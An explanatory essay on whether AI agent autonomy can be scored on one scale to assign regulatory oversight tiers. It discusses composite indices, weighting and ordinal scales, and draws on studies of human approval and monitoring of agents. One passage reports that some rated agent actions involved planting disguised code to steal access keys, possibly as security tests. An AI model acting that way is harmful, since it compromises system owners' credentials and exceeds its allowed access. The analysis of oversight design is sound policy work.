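# Can autonomy be ranked on one scale for regulation and risk tiers?

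## What autonomy levels, risk tiers and composite indices are

An autonomy level is a single ordered label, usually a number, for how much an automated system does without a human. Engineers have sorted machines this way since the 1970s. The levels of driving automation made the practice familiar, and researchers, companies and governments now propose levels for AI agents too. Levels appeal to regulators, who have to decide which systems need approval before use, which need constant monitoring, and which need only logging and occasional checks. Deciding case by case is slow, and two officials may decide the same case differently. With one number per system, a regulator could write a simple rule, such as requiring approval before use for every system at level 4 or above.

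In October 2026, a global financial watchdog called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Canada already attaches duties to a score, though the rules cover automated administrative decisions rather than agents specifically. A department that wants to automate such a decision must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, decision type, impact and data (Government of Canada, 2025). The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four impact levels (Government of Canada, 2025). The level determines which safeguards the department must apply. The score measures impact, not autonomy, but a regulator who wanted to base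 duties on an autonomy score would need much the same system of questions, weights and levels.

### Agents, deployments, levels and tiers

"AI agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. For oversight, a useful definition is that an AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, not only by answering. A tool here is any software through which the agent acts, such as a web browser or a payment interface.

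A deployment is an agent as installed and configured in one place, with its tools, permissions and human checks. The same product can read invoices at one company and pay them at another, so it makes little sense to give the product only one level.

A risk tier is a class of systems that rules subject to the same oversight duties, such as approval before use, monitoring, incident reporting or a means of stopping the system. An autonomy level only describes a system, so a regulator who writes "all level 4 agents need approval" is using a level as a tier. The level must then group systems correctly by whether they need approval, as well as by how autonomous they are.

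A composite index is one number computed from scores on several properties. The standard manual, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), uses as its running example the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures, such as patents per head and years of schooling, into one figure per country. An autonomy level can come from a composite index, but people assign many levels by choosing the description that fits from a set.

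### What autonomy is not

People often say "autonomy" when they mean what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, or how much harm it could cause.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. An agent's level therefore depends on how it is designed, and their running example describes five versions of an agent at five levels of autonomy, all with the same model, tools, environment and user request. They also describe an agent that runs unwatched in the background all day with only a calculator as a tool, which makes it highly autonomous even though it can do almost nothing. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback can do more but is less autonomous.

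A system may also be capable of more autonomy than it is permitted. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a signature. They give each system two levels, one for what it can do and one for how much autonomy the company allows it. The permitted level cannot exceed the capability level, and a risk assessment determines how far below it the agent must stay. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest permitted level, where a person starts every task, they advise against deploying the application in its current form. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, makes the same distinction: a robot's ability to run a warehouse by itself does not authorize it to work at the same level of autonomy in a care home.

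"Permission" can mean permission to proceed without asking, which Zheng and colleagues grade, or action authority, meaning the kinds of action open to the agent, from reading data to moving money. An agent can have a great deal of one and little of the other. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy and separately calls for each agent to run at a clearly labelled permission level, such as "read only" or "draft only".

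The same Canadian guide says that risk and opportunity both generally rise with autonomy. That seems right as a tendency, but duties apply to individual systems, which can depart widely from it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic researchers had the company's model Claude rate nearly a million individual tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. A regulator who ranked these two by autonomy alone would put the heavier duties on the meeting reminders. The ratings are a model's estimates, and the researchers could not tell which actions were real and which were simulated, so the exact scores deserve little trust,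 but the ordering is harder to dismiss.

The same research gives a reason to assign autonomy levels to deployments rather than products, because one product's autonomy varied with its users' experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent.

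### From undersea robots to AI agents

The usual starting point for levels is Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on underwater vehicles and manipulators that a person controls from a distance. Fully autonomous robots would have suited some of this work, but nobody had them or knew how to build them. The levels were a way of laying out the designs in between. The original table ran to three pages. Later authors usually condense it to a list like this one:

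1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
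10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The levels on the list describe different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern who comes up with the options, 5 and 6 concern approval, and 7 to 9 concern whether the human is told. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, doubt that the levels form a true order. A computer that only gathers and filters options may hold most of the power if the human has no other way of learning what the options are, even though it looks less autonomous than one that chooses among them.

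Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Most later users forgot this limit, and people applied the table to whole jobs and teams. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The restriction matters because autonomy is relative to a task. As Johnson and colleagues observe, almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough.

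The idea entered the law through cars, with the six driving levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE. Proposals for AI agents draw on both these levels and the earlier work. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adapts the driving levels into five tiers, each defined by what the agent does and by the fallback, meaning who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue. Autonomy is one of four axes, and the others cover where the agent may work, what it may do and what contains it. The paper also warns against reading its top tier as the most dangerous, because a top-tier agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than an agent one tier down with an unreliable human backup.

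### Five steps from a system to its duties

Getting from a system to a list of duties by arithmetic takes five steps. Someone has to

1. choose the properties that count,
2. score the system on each,
3. give each property a weight, the factor by which its score counts,
4. combine the weighted scores into one number, and
5. cut the range of that number into tiers, with duties attached to each.

In the simplest version, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the index is

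$$I = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

and a system lands in a higher tier when $I$ passes a cut-off.

The first four steps condense the ten that the OECD handbook recommends for building an index, which also include filling in missing data and testing how far the results depend on the builder's choices. The handbook has no counterpart to the fifth step because it deals with indices that compare and rank countries, and a ranking needs no cut-offs. It treats a composite indicator as a way to start a discussion, whereas a regulator uses a tier to reach a decision. Even for starting a discussion, the handbook records an unresolved dispute about whether to combine indicators. Supporters think a single figure can capture something real and attracts attention that a table of separate indicators would not. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators, mainly because they consider the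 weighting arbitrary.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, go through all five steps for AI agents. They choose twelve properties, among them autonomy, action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity. They score each from 1 to 3; for action authority, 1 means read-only or advisory and 3 means full authority to execute transactions. They average the scores with equal weights and also record the highest single score. They then define three tiers. The lowest calls for measures such as documentation and audit logs, the middle one adds measures such as a kill switch, and the highest adds third-party validation.

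Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an agent with any score of 3 is high risk, and one with no 3 but at least one 2 is medium risk. An agent with only 1s is low risk, and its average is exactly 1. The average, which they include to separate medium from low, therefore never changes the tier. Apart from a separate adjustment for the agent's autonomy level, the tier depends only on the highest score. Nothing is wrong with a highest-score rule, but a reader who skimmed the method could easily assume that the average also affects the tier.

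Anyone who defines levels without calculating a score still chooses properties, weights and cut-offs, but does so implicitly. Feng and colleagues sort agents by the user's role, which in effect gives every other property a weight of zero. This is reasonable for measuring autonomy but less so for assigning duties. The boundaries between their roles are cut-offs described in words.

When the description of a level combines several properties, its wording also determines how much weight each one gets. The Canadian guide illustrates its four levels with the scheduling of a meeting. At level 3, the system schedules the meeting itself under delegated permissions. At level 4, it monitors people's availability and "proposes or executes" changes. Read literally, this places a system that continuously monitors calendars but only proposes changes above one that sends invitations by itself, so monitoring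 counts for more than the authority to act. This does little harm in the guide, which offers the example as an illustration and attaches no duties to it. In a statute, the same wording would set that weighting without anyone having debated it.

### Three agents and a fourth

Suppose a regulator scores agents from 1 to 5 on four properties, where a higher score always means more reason for oversight.

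| Agent | Independence from approval | Action authority | Irreversibility | Length of unchecked work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Payments assistant | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The research agent reads and summarizes for hours with nobody checking, but it cannot change anything. The payments assistant moves money that is hard to get back, working in short bursts and mostly with a person's approval. The coding agent edits software and sometimes asks for approval, and its users can usually undo its changes.

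Which of them needs the most oversight? One answer would be beyond dispute. An agent dominates another if it scores at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. Here nobody dominates anybody. The research agent beats both of the others on independence and unchecked work and loses to both on authority and irreversibility. The payments assistant beats the coding agent on authority and irreversibility and loses on the other two. Under the simple index, the research agent's lead over the payments assistant is

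$$3w_1 - 4w_2 - 4w_3 + 4w_4$$

and whether that is positive depends on weights that the regulator has yet to choose.

A drafting assistant that writes emails for a person to send has scores of 2, 2, 1 and 2. The coding agent scores exactly one point higher on every property, so its lead is $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4$, which is positive as long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. Even if the scores aren't added, the drafting assistant cannot rank above the coding agent under any rule in which a higher score never lowers the outcome, though the two can tie if both fall in the same tier. The regulator therefore doesn't need to settle the weights to compare this pair.

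Dominance leaves many pairs of agents unranked, though. The only pair it ranks in the example is the coding agent over the drafting assistant. The research agent doesn't dominate the drafting assistant because it has less authority, and the payments assistant doesn't because it works unchecked for less time. Longer lists of properties make dominance rarer. If all scores were independent and random, with every value equally likely, one of two agents would dominate the other about 26 percent of the time on four properties scored 1 to 5. On twelve properties scored 1 to 3, as in the framework of Liu and colleagues, the figure drops to about 1.5 percent. Real scores tend to be positively correlated, which raises both figures. Dominance also depends on the first two steps. If the regulator added a property for the sensitivity of the data an agent handles, and the drafting assistant read confidential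 mail while the coding agent saw only public code, the coding agent would no longer dominate the drafting assistant.

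## Which properties are scored and what the scores mean

The four properties in the example are one possible choice. People who design autonomy scales disagree about whether to score only how much the human does or also how hard the work is and how much the system can change in the world.

### What the leading schemes count

Feng and colleagues score only the human's part. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user:

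1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control directly.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a signature for a consequential action.
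5. Observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

In Feng and colleagues' running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user decides what to read, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan and revises it after the user comments. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. Because only the user's role changes, Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability.

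A capable agent can clearly have low autonomy, since a developer can make it stop and ask. It is harder to keep autonomy separate from capability when the agent is weak, as the test proposed by Feng and colleagues shows. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then more and more help until the agent passes, and the amount of help determines the level. But a weak agent needs more help than a strong one. An unreliable agent that never asks anybody anything belongs at level 5 by design, yet it would fail the unassisted round and, if the evaluator found a way to help it, be rated level 4 or lower. A regulator who based duties on the result would regulate the agent more lightly because it was unreliable.

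People can also disagree about which role fits a particular agent. The user of the payments assistant mostly approves payments, so the natural label is approver, level 4. But Feng and colleagues also write that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which is close to how the payments assistant works. In the example, it scores only 2 for independence from approval.

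Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also separate autonomy from other characteristics, but they score those characteristics too. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it from 0 to 5 on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. They also grade efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters to people), goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent also treat autonomy as one of several dimensions, and their five include learning and consistency over time.

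Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems: the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two language models that are now long out of date, and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which can only play Go, ties on autonomy with Claude, which can operate a web browser. ChatGPT-3.5 comes last on autonomy but ties for first on generality. Three of the six pairs can be ranked by dominance: Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo.

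The same level number can mean different degrees of autonomy on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 30 widely used agents, treats level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A statute that used the threshold "level 3 and above" would have to name the scale.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides autonomy by function. A system can acquire information, analyze it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision, and each of these functions can have its own level of automation. The research agent would rate high on acquiring and analyzing information and very low on carrying out decisions, a difference that one overall level would hide.

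Coding agents show a similar division in practice. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Whether the typical session is high or low in autonomy depends on which decisions one counts.

Other schemes define autonomy more broadly. NIST, the US standards agency, developed the ALFUS framework for unmanned systems such as military and rescue robots. The online guide *Autonomy levels* explains that ALFUS is a model for combining several test metrics into an autonomy level and does not test anything itself. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes metrics along the three axes of human independence, mission complexity and environmental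 complexity. Mission complexity includes planning, collaboration and situation awareness. Two robots that both work without a human can therefore differ in autonomy if one searches a collapsed building and the other mows a lawn, whereas Feng and colleagues' definition would rate them equally.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the code that runs an agent for two attributes of autonomy, impact and oversight. An agent could therefore score as more autonomous after gaining a more powerful tool, even if its user approved the same share of its actions as before. Inspecting code takes little effort and doesn't require running a risky agent. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how users and agents interact.

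### One trait or several causes of risk

Whether it makes sense to merge such properties depends on how they are related. Autonomy might be a single trait with several signs, just as a fever raises temperature readings from the mouth, ear and armpit. Those readings rise together because they have the same cause, so any one is a fair substitute for the others, and averaging them cancels out some of the error.

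Or the properties might be separate causes that happen to add up to something people care about. A bereavement, a divorce and the loss of a job all add to a person's stress, but most people who lose their jobs have not just been bereaved. Dropping bereavement from an index of stress would change what the index measures. And because the causes are separate, averaging them doesn't cancel any error, and the researcher has to justify how much weight each one gets.

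For oversight, the four properties in the example look like separate causes of concern. Authority to move money is one cause and a long stretch of unchecked work is another, but neither produces the other. Whether an action can be reversed often depends on facts outside the agent, such as whether a bank will refund a mistaken transfer.

Properties with separate causes can still rise together in practice. Perhaps companies give the most authority to the same agents that they leave unsupervised. If so, a single score would lose little information, however autonomy is defined. We can test this by checking whether the properties rise together across real systems. Regulators should treat a strong correlation with some care, because it could reflect the current market and disappear when someone builds a different kind of product. A weak correlation is more decisive, because a single score can't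 represent both authority and unchecked work if they don't rise together.

### Do the properties rise together?

The ideal study would score several hundred deployments on every property and publish the correlations. The data from 2025 and 2026 are less direct, and the results vary by property.

Some properties, such as breadth and authority to act, are closely linked. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them by whether they read data, reason about it or act on something outside the agent, and by whether they work in a narrow setting or a general one such as the open web. Among general-purpose tool packages, 94 percent of downloads included the ability to act. Among downloaded tools that only read data, 95 percent were narrow. The link is partly mechanical,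 because an agent that can control a browser can click on anything in it.

How much the model decides and how long it works also seem to be linked. Anthropic found that Claude took about 8 actions per instruction in sessions where users made more than 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80 percent of the decisions about what to do. In an earlier study of agent autonomy, it found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

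The link with potential for harm is much weaker. Stein matched the tools to occupations and compared each occupation's number of action tools with how consequential its workers say their decisions are. A curve fitted to the data explained about 3 percent of the variation. Finance had many more action tools than the overall pattern predicts. This evidence is indirect because it compares occupations rather than agents, but it doesn't support the idea that the ability to act and the stakes rise together.

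Anthropic's ratings of tool calls, which include the earlier examples of meeting reminders and sodium containers, are more directly relevant to autonomy and risk. Most groups of actions had low risk, while autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. One of the few groups that scored high on both was planting disguised code to steal access keys, which averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

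Caution probably explains part of the weak correlation between autonomy and risk. Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. If designers and users limit autonomy where a mistake could do serious harm, autonomy and risk will look unrelated, or even opposed, while that caution lasts. A regulator who relaxed approval requirements because the correlation was weak could strengthen it by allowing more autonomy in high-risk tasks.

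Two measures of human involvement can move in opposite directions. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code rely more on automatic approval than new users do, but also interrupt more, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from approving every action to watching for trouble. An index would therefore show oversight falling or rising with experience, depending on whether it scored only approvals or only interruptions.

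A user can also leave a system alone without giving it much to decide. The January edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* (2026) gives the example of asking for a paragraph to be translated into French, where the user says almost nothing after the first instruction but the model has few decisions to make. The report covers a million conversations on the Claude.ai website and a million exchanges through the programming interface (API), which is used mostly by businesses. Users handed over the task with little back-and-forth in 64 percent of the API exchanges and 32 percent of the website conversations, yet website users gave the model more autonomy on average. Software development and everyday personal tasks had about the same average autonomy, around 3.5 out of 5, although the software tasks would have taken a person nearly twice as long without AI.

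The catalog by Staufer and colleagues shows how much two agents at the same level can differ. They place Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that works on the open web, at levels 4 to 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, reach level 5 when events trigger them automatically, but they work mainly inside a company's own databases and tools. The catalog also confirms that scoring whole products works poorly, because a product's level can vary with how it is used. Breeze agents are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is setting them up, and ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to 4 depending on what the user asks for.

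The catalog can't settle whether autonomy, goal complexity, generality and ability to affect the environment reflect a single trait, because Staufer and colleagues included only agents that had a good deal of all four. They left out any agent with a lot of one and little of another, and such agents would be evidence against a single trait.

The evidence favors treating the properties as a bundle of separate causes. The strongest links are between features of how an agent works, such as its breadth, the complexity of its goals and the length of its turns. Autonomy is a poor guide to the consequences of an agent's mistakes, which are what a regulator most needs to know.

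### Why averaging the scores is unsafe

If the regulator averages the properties with equal weights, the payments assistant gets 3.25, the research agent 3.00 and the coding agent 2.75. But averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5, and nothing in the scoring justifies that.

Scores like these usually form an ordinal scale, meaning that the numbers give only an order. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have finished a second or an hour behind the winner. The gaps between autonomy levels can also vary. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent that earns money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so once its user gives a simple approval. They judge the risks to be similar, so in that case moving from level 4 to level 5 adds little risk.

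If only the order matters, the regulator could just as well write different numbers, as long as they come in the same order. A conclusion that changes when the labels change came from the labels. Take 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 in place of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Agent | Original scores | Average | New scores | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments assistant | 2, 5, 5, 1 | 3.25 | 3, 5, 5, 1 | 14 |
| Research agent | 5, 1, 1, 5 | 3.00 | 5, 1, 1, 5 | 12 |
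| Coding agent | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 2.75 | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 15 |

The coding agent moves from last to first, although the agents and the judgments about which scores are higher than others have not changed.

A little algebra shows where the order is fragile. Keep the bottom score at 1 and the top at 5, and write $f(2)$ and $f(3)$ for the numbers that replace 2 and 3. The totals are

$$\text{payments} = 11 + f(2), \qquad \text{research} = 12, \qquad \text{coding} = f(2) + 3f(3)$$

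The payments assistant always scores higher than the research agent, because $f(2)$ is greater than 1. Between the payments assistant and the coding agent, $f(2)$ cancels out, and the payments assistant scores higher only if $f(3)$ is below $11/3$, or about 3.67. The order therefore depends on how bad a score of 3 is. If the distance from 1 to 3 is more than twice the distance from 3 to 5, the coding agent needs more oversight.

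That still assumes the same relabelling suits every property, but there is no particular reason it should, because a 5 for unchecked work and a 5 for irreversibility are on different scales. If the regulator raises the score for the longest stretches of unchecked work to 8 and changes nothing else, the research agent overtakes the payments assistant, 15 to 13.

If each property's scores can be relabelled separately, the ranking of two agents always holds only when one dominates the other. When each agent scores higher than the other on some property, the regulator can stretch one scale or another to put either agent ahead. The coding agent dominates the drafting assistant, so it ranks higher under any such relabelling.

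The same assumption can enter a scheme without anyone calculating an average. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel get their efficacy level from a grid that combines the agent's degree of impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with its environment (simulated, mediated or physical). In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people. Each step up in impact or environment adds 1 to the level, except that an agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. Comprehensive impact in a simulation therefore gets the same level, 3, as constrained impact in the physical world, though total control of a video game may be less serious than a little control over a factory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough guide and say that the relative weight of the environments may need adjusting.

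### Whether better scales can fix this

Averaging can reasonably be defended. The relabelling in the table is rather extreme, since it makes the step from 1 to 2 four times as large as the step from 4 to 5. A careful designer can write an anchor (a description with examples) for each score and choose the anchors so that the steps are roughly equal. Averages will then be approximately right, and small errors in the spacing won't change most rankings.

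Ranking autonomy on one scale can work, but it needs evidence that different people give the same system the same score, and that the steps between scores are about equal in some respect that matters for oversight.

Stein's raters agreed fairly well about what a tool does, but less well about the broader judgments that an autonomy index would need. The raters, who had graduate degrees in machine learning, labeled samples of the tools and tool packages. Stein measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Kappa was about 0.7 for whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, 0.42 for the autonomy level of payment tools, and 0.3 for whether a package is general or narrow.

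Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. The human labels matched the model's 83 percent of the time for the autonomy of payment tools and 81 percent of the time for whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, differ widely. A likely reason is that labels often match by chance when most items belong in one category.

Staufer and colleagues report finding discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 entries in their catalog and resolving them through discussion. Because the entries include release dates and prices as well as autonomy levels, the low figure is weak evidence of how often two people would independently choose the same level.

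Scores from a language model need the same checks. Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's judgments of human involvement by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human who wasn't there. Because these errors run in one direction, they do not cancel out over a million tool calls. The researchers chose not to write strict criteria for each autonomy and risk score, so that the model could take unexpected circumstances into account. This flexibility has odd results, such as an average risk score of 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency for profit, half the score for retrieving medical records. The averages also assume that the steps between scores are equal, so the gap between 8.0 and 7.5 means very little, although a gap as large as that between 8.0 and 3.2 is unlikely to come from uneven steps alone.

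Agreement among inspectors doesn't make the steps on a scale equal. Ten inspectors could all score an agent as a 3 without knowing how far a 3 is from a 4. To compare the steps, the regulator needs a measure outside the scale, which for irreversibility could be the average cost of fixing a mistake. If each step up adds about the same cost, the steps are equal for that purpose. Checking this would require records of incidents at every score, and there may be few at the top because agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely.

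Even with natural units such as minutes or dollars, a regulator must choose how to space the scores. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, while Anthropic found that one turn in a thousand runs for more than 45 minutes. Suppose a regulator scores unchecked work from 1 to 5 across that range. If each step adds the same number of minutes, a five-minute turn rounds to a score of 1. If each step multiplies the time by the same factor, about 2.8, the same turn rounds to 3. Which scale tracks risk depends on how harm builds up while nobody is watching, and that can't be determined from the length of the turns alone.

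The Rasch model, which psychologists developed for test scores, can turn ordinal ratings into a scale with equal units. But it works only if all the ratings reflect one underlying trait, and the usage data suggest that ratings of the properties that matter for oversight do not.

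## How the choice of weights decides the ranking

Even if every step on every scale were equal, the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give each property. When these weights sum to 1, the simple index is a weighted average.

In a weighted average, the weights set how many points on one property offset a point on another, though people tend to read them as measures of importance. Suppose irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and unchecked work a weight of 0.1. Since 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 × 4, a one-point drop in irreversibility cancels out a four-point rise in unchecked work, which is the full range of a scale from 1 to 5. An agent that somebody checks every few minutes would get the same index as one that works unchecked all day, if the second scored one point lower on irreversibility and they matched on everything else. Someone who called irreversibility "four times as important"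 might not accept that result.

The rate also depends on the units. If the regulator rescored unchecked work on a scale from 1 to 9, splitting each old step in two, and left the weight at 0.1, unchecked work would count twice as much as before, even though nobody had changed their mind about its importance.

### Four rankings of the same three agents

Independence and unchecked work both describe how little a human is involved. Authority and irreversibility describe how much damage a mistake could do. Let $u$ be the joint weight of the first pair, so that the second pair gets $1-u$, and split the weight equally within each pair. The research agent's index is then

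$$\frac{u}{2}(5+5) + \frac{1-u}{2}(1+1) = 1 + 4u$$

and the same calculation gives $5 - 3.5u$ for the payments assistant and $2.5 + 0.5u$ for the coding agent. As $u$ rises, the order changes three times.

| Joint weight $u$ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.429 | Payments assistant | Coding agent | Research agent |
| 0.429 to 0.533 | Payments assistant | Research agent | Coding agent |
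| 0.533 to 0.625 | Research agent | Payments assistant | Coding agent |
| Above 0.625 | Research agent | Coding agent | Payments assistant |

Equal weights correspond to $u = 0.5$, which is close to one of the crossing points. A regulator who raised the joint weight from 50 to 54 percent would change which agent ranked first.

The coding agent never comes first, even if all four weights are set separately. The research agent and the payments assistant average 3.5, 3, 3 and 3 on the four scores, while the coding agent has 3, 3, 2 and 3. Since the coding agent is never above that average, its index can't be higher than both of theirs, whatever the weights. The four rankings in the table are therefore the only ones that weights can produce, apart from ties. A regulator who thought that moderate scores on everything made an agent the most dangerous of the three couldn't express that view through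 weights. They would need a different scale, like the relabelling that put the coding agent first earlier, or a different way of combining the scores.

### Ways of setting the weights

The OECD handbook accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, but argues that an index can still be valid if its builders are open about their choices. Each of the usual methods depends on an assumption that a regulator might not share.

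Equal weights are still a choice, because they set every rate of exchange at one point for one point. They also make the result depend on how finely the regulator divides the list of properties. Suppose the regulator replaces unchecked work with two properties, the number of minutes and the number of actions between checks, and gives each agent its old unchecked-work score on both. With five equal weights, the research agent moves into first place, averaging 3.4 against 2.8 for the other two, because unchecked work now counts twice.

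In expert allocation, each expert divides, say, 100 tokens among the properties, and the regulator averages the results. The experts will probably allocate tokens by importance, but the index will use them as rates of exchange between properties. Averaging can also produce a ranking that none of the experts holds. Suppose one expert gives independence and unchecked work a combined 30 tokens, which ranks the payments assistant first, the coding agent second and the research agent third. Another gives them 70, which reverses the order. Both experts put the coding agent second, but their average of 50 tokens puts it last.

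Pairwise comparison breaks the judgment into smaller questions. In the best-known version, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two properties at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. If authority is twice as important as independence, and independence is three times as important as unchecked work, then authority should be six times as important as unchecked work. If an expert answers "four" instead, the method measures the inconsistency and finds the weights that best fit all the answers. But consistent answers about importance can still produce the wrong trade-offs between properties. It would be better to ask experts directly how much more unchecked work they would accept in return for a one-point reduction in irreversibility.

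Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal components analysis finds combinations of properties that capture as much of the variation among cases as possible. The OECD handbook explains that such weights correct for overlap between correlated indicators and do not measure importance. They also depend on technical choices. In the handbook's Technology Achievement Index example, the university indicator gets a weight of 0.16 from principal components and 0.02 from maximum likelihood, another standard technique. A more serious problem for a regulator is that correlations among agents don't measure how bad an irreversible mistake is. The weights could also change whenever a new kind of product entered the market, even if the old products stayed the same.

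The last method gives each case the weights that suit it best. The OECD handbook calls this the "benefit of the doubt" approach, and with it Finland, the United States and Sweden tie for first on the Technology Achievement Index. The approach is defensible for countries because a government may have neglected patents to spend more on schools, and outsiders have no obvious right to overrule its priorities.

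The argument fails for agents. If developers could choose any weights that summed to 1, each would put all the weight on the property where their agent scored lowest. The research agent, the payments assistant and the drafting assistant would each get an index of 1, and the coding agent would get 2 and face the heaviest oversight. A cautious regulator could instead give each agent its least favorable weights, and so its highest score.

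Equal weights and expert allocation are the easiest of these methods to explain and to challenge in public, which is important in regulation. With either method, the regulator should fix the weights before scoring any agents, because someone who knew the scores in the example could choose which agent ranked first by changing $u$ by a few hundredths.

### Testing how much the weights matter

No method removes the need to choose weights, but the builder of an index can test how much the ranking depends on them. In a sensitivity analysis, the builder recalculates the index with many reasonable sets of weights and reports how often each ranking stays the same. The OECD handbook calls measuring this variation "uncertainty analysis" and uses "sensitivity analysis" only for tracing the variation back to particular choices.

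Suppose the regulator regards every value of $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6 as equally reasonable. The payments assistant comes first for 67 percent of those values and the research agent for 33 percent. Only 52 percent of the values give the same full order as equal weights (payments, research, coding). If the regulator instead treats every combination of the four weights as equally likely, the payments assistant comes first about 55 percent of the time. The coding agent dominates the drafting assistant, so it ranks higher every time in both tests. A regulator could defend putting the coding agent in a higher tier than the drafting assistant, but would have trouble using the index alone to justify heavier duties for the payments assistant than for the research agent.

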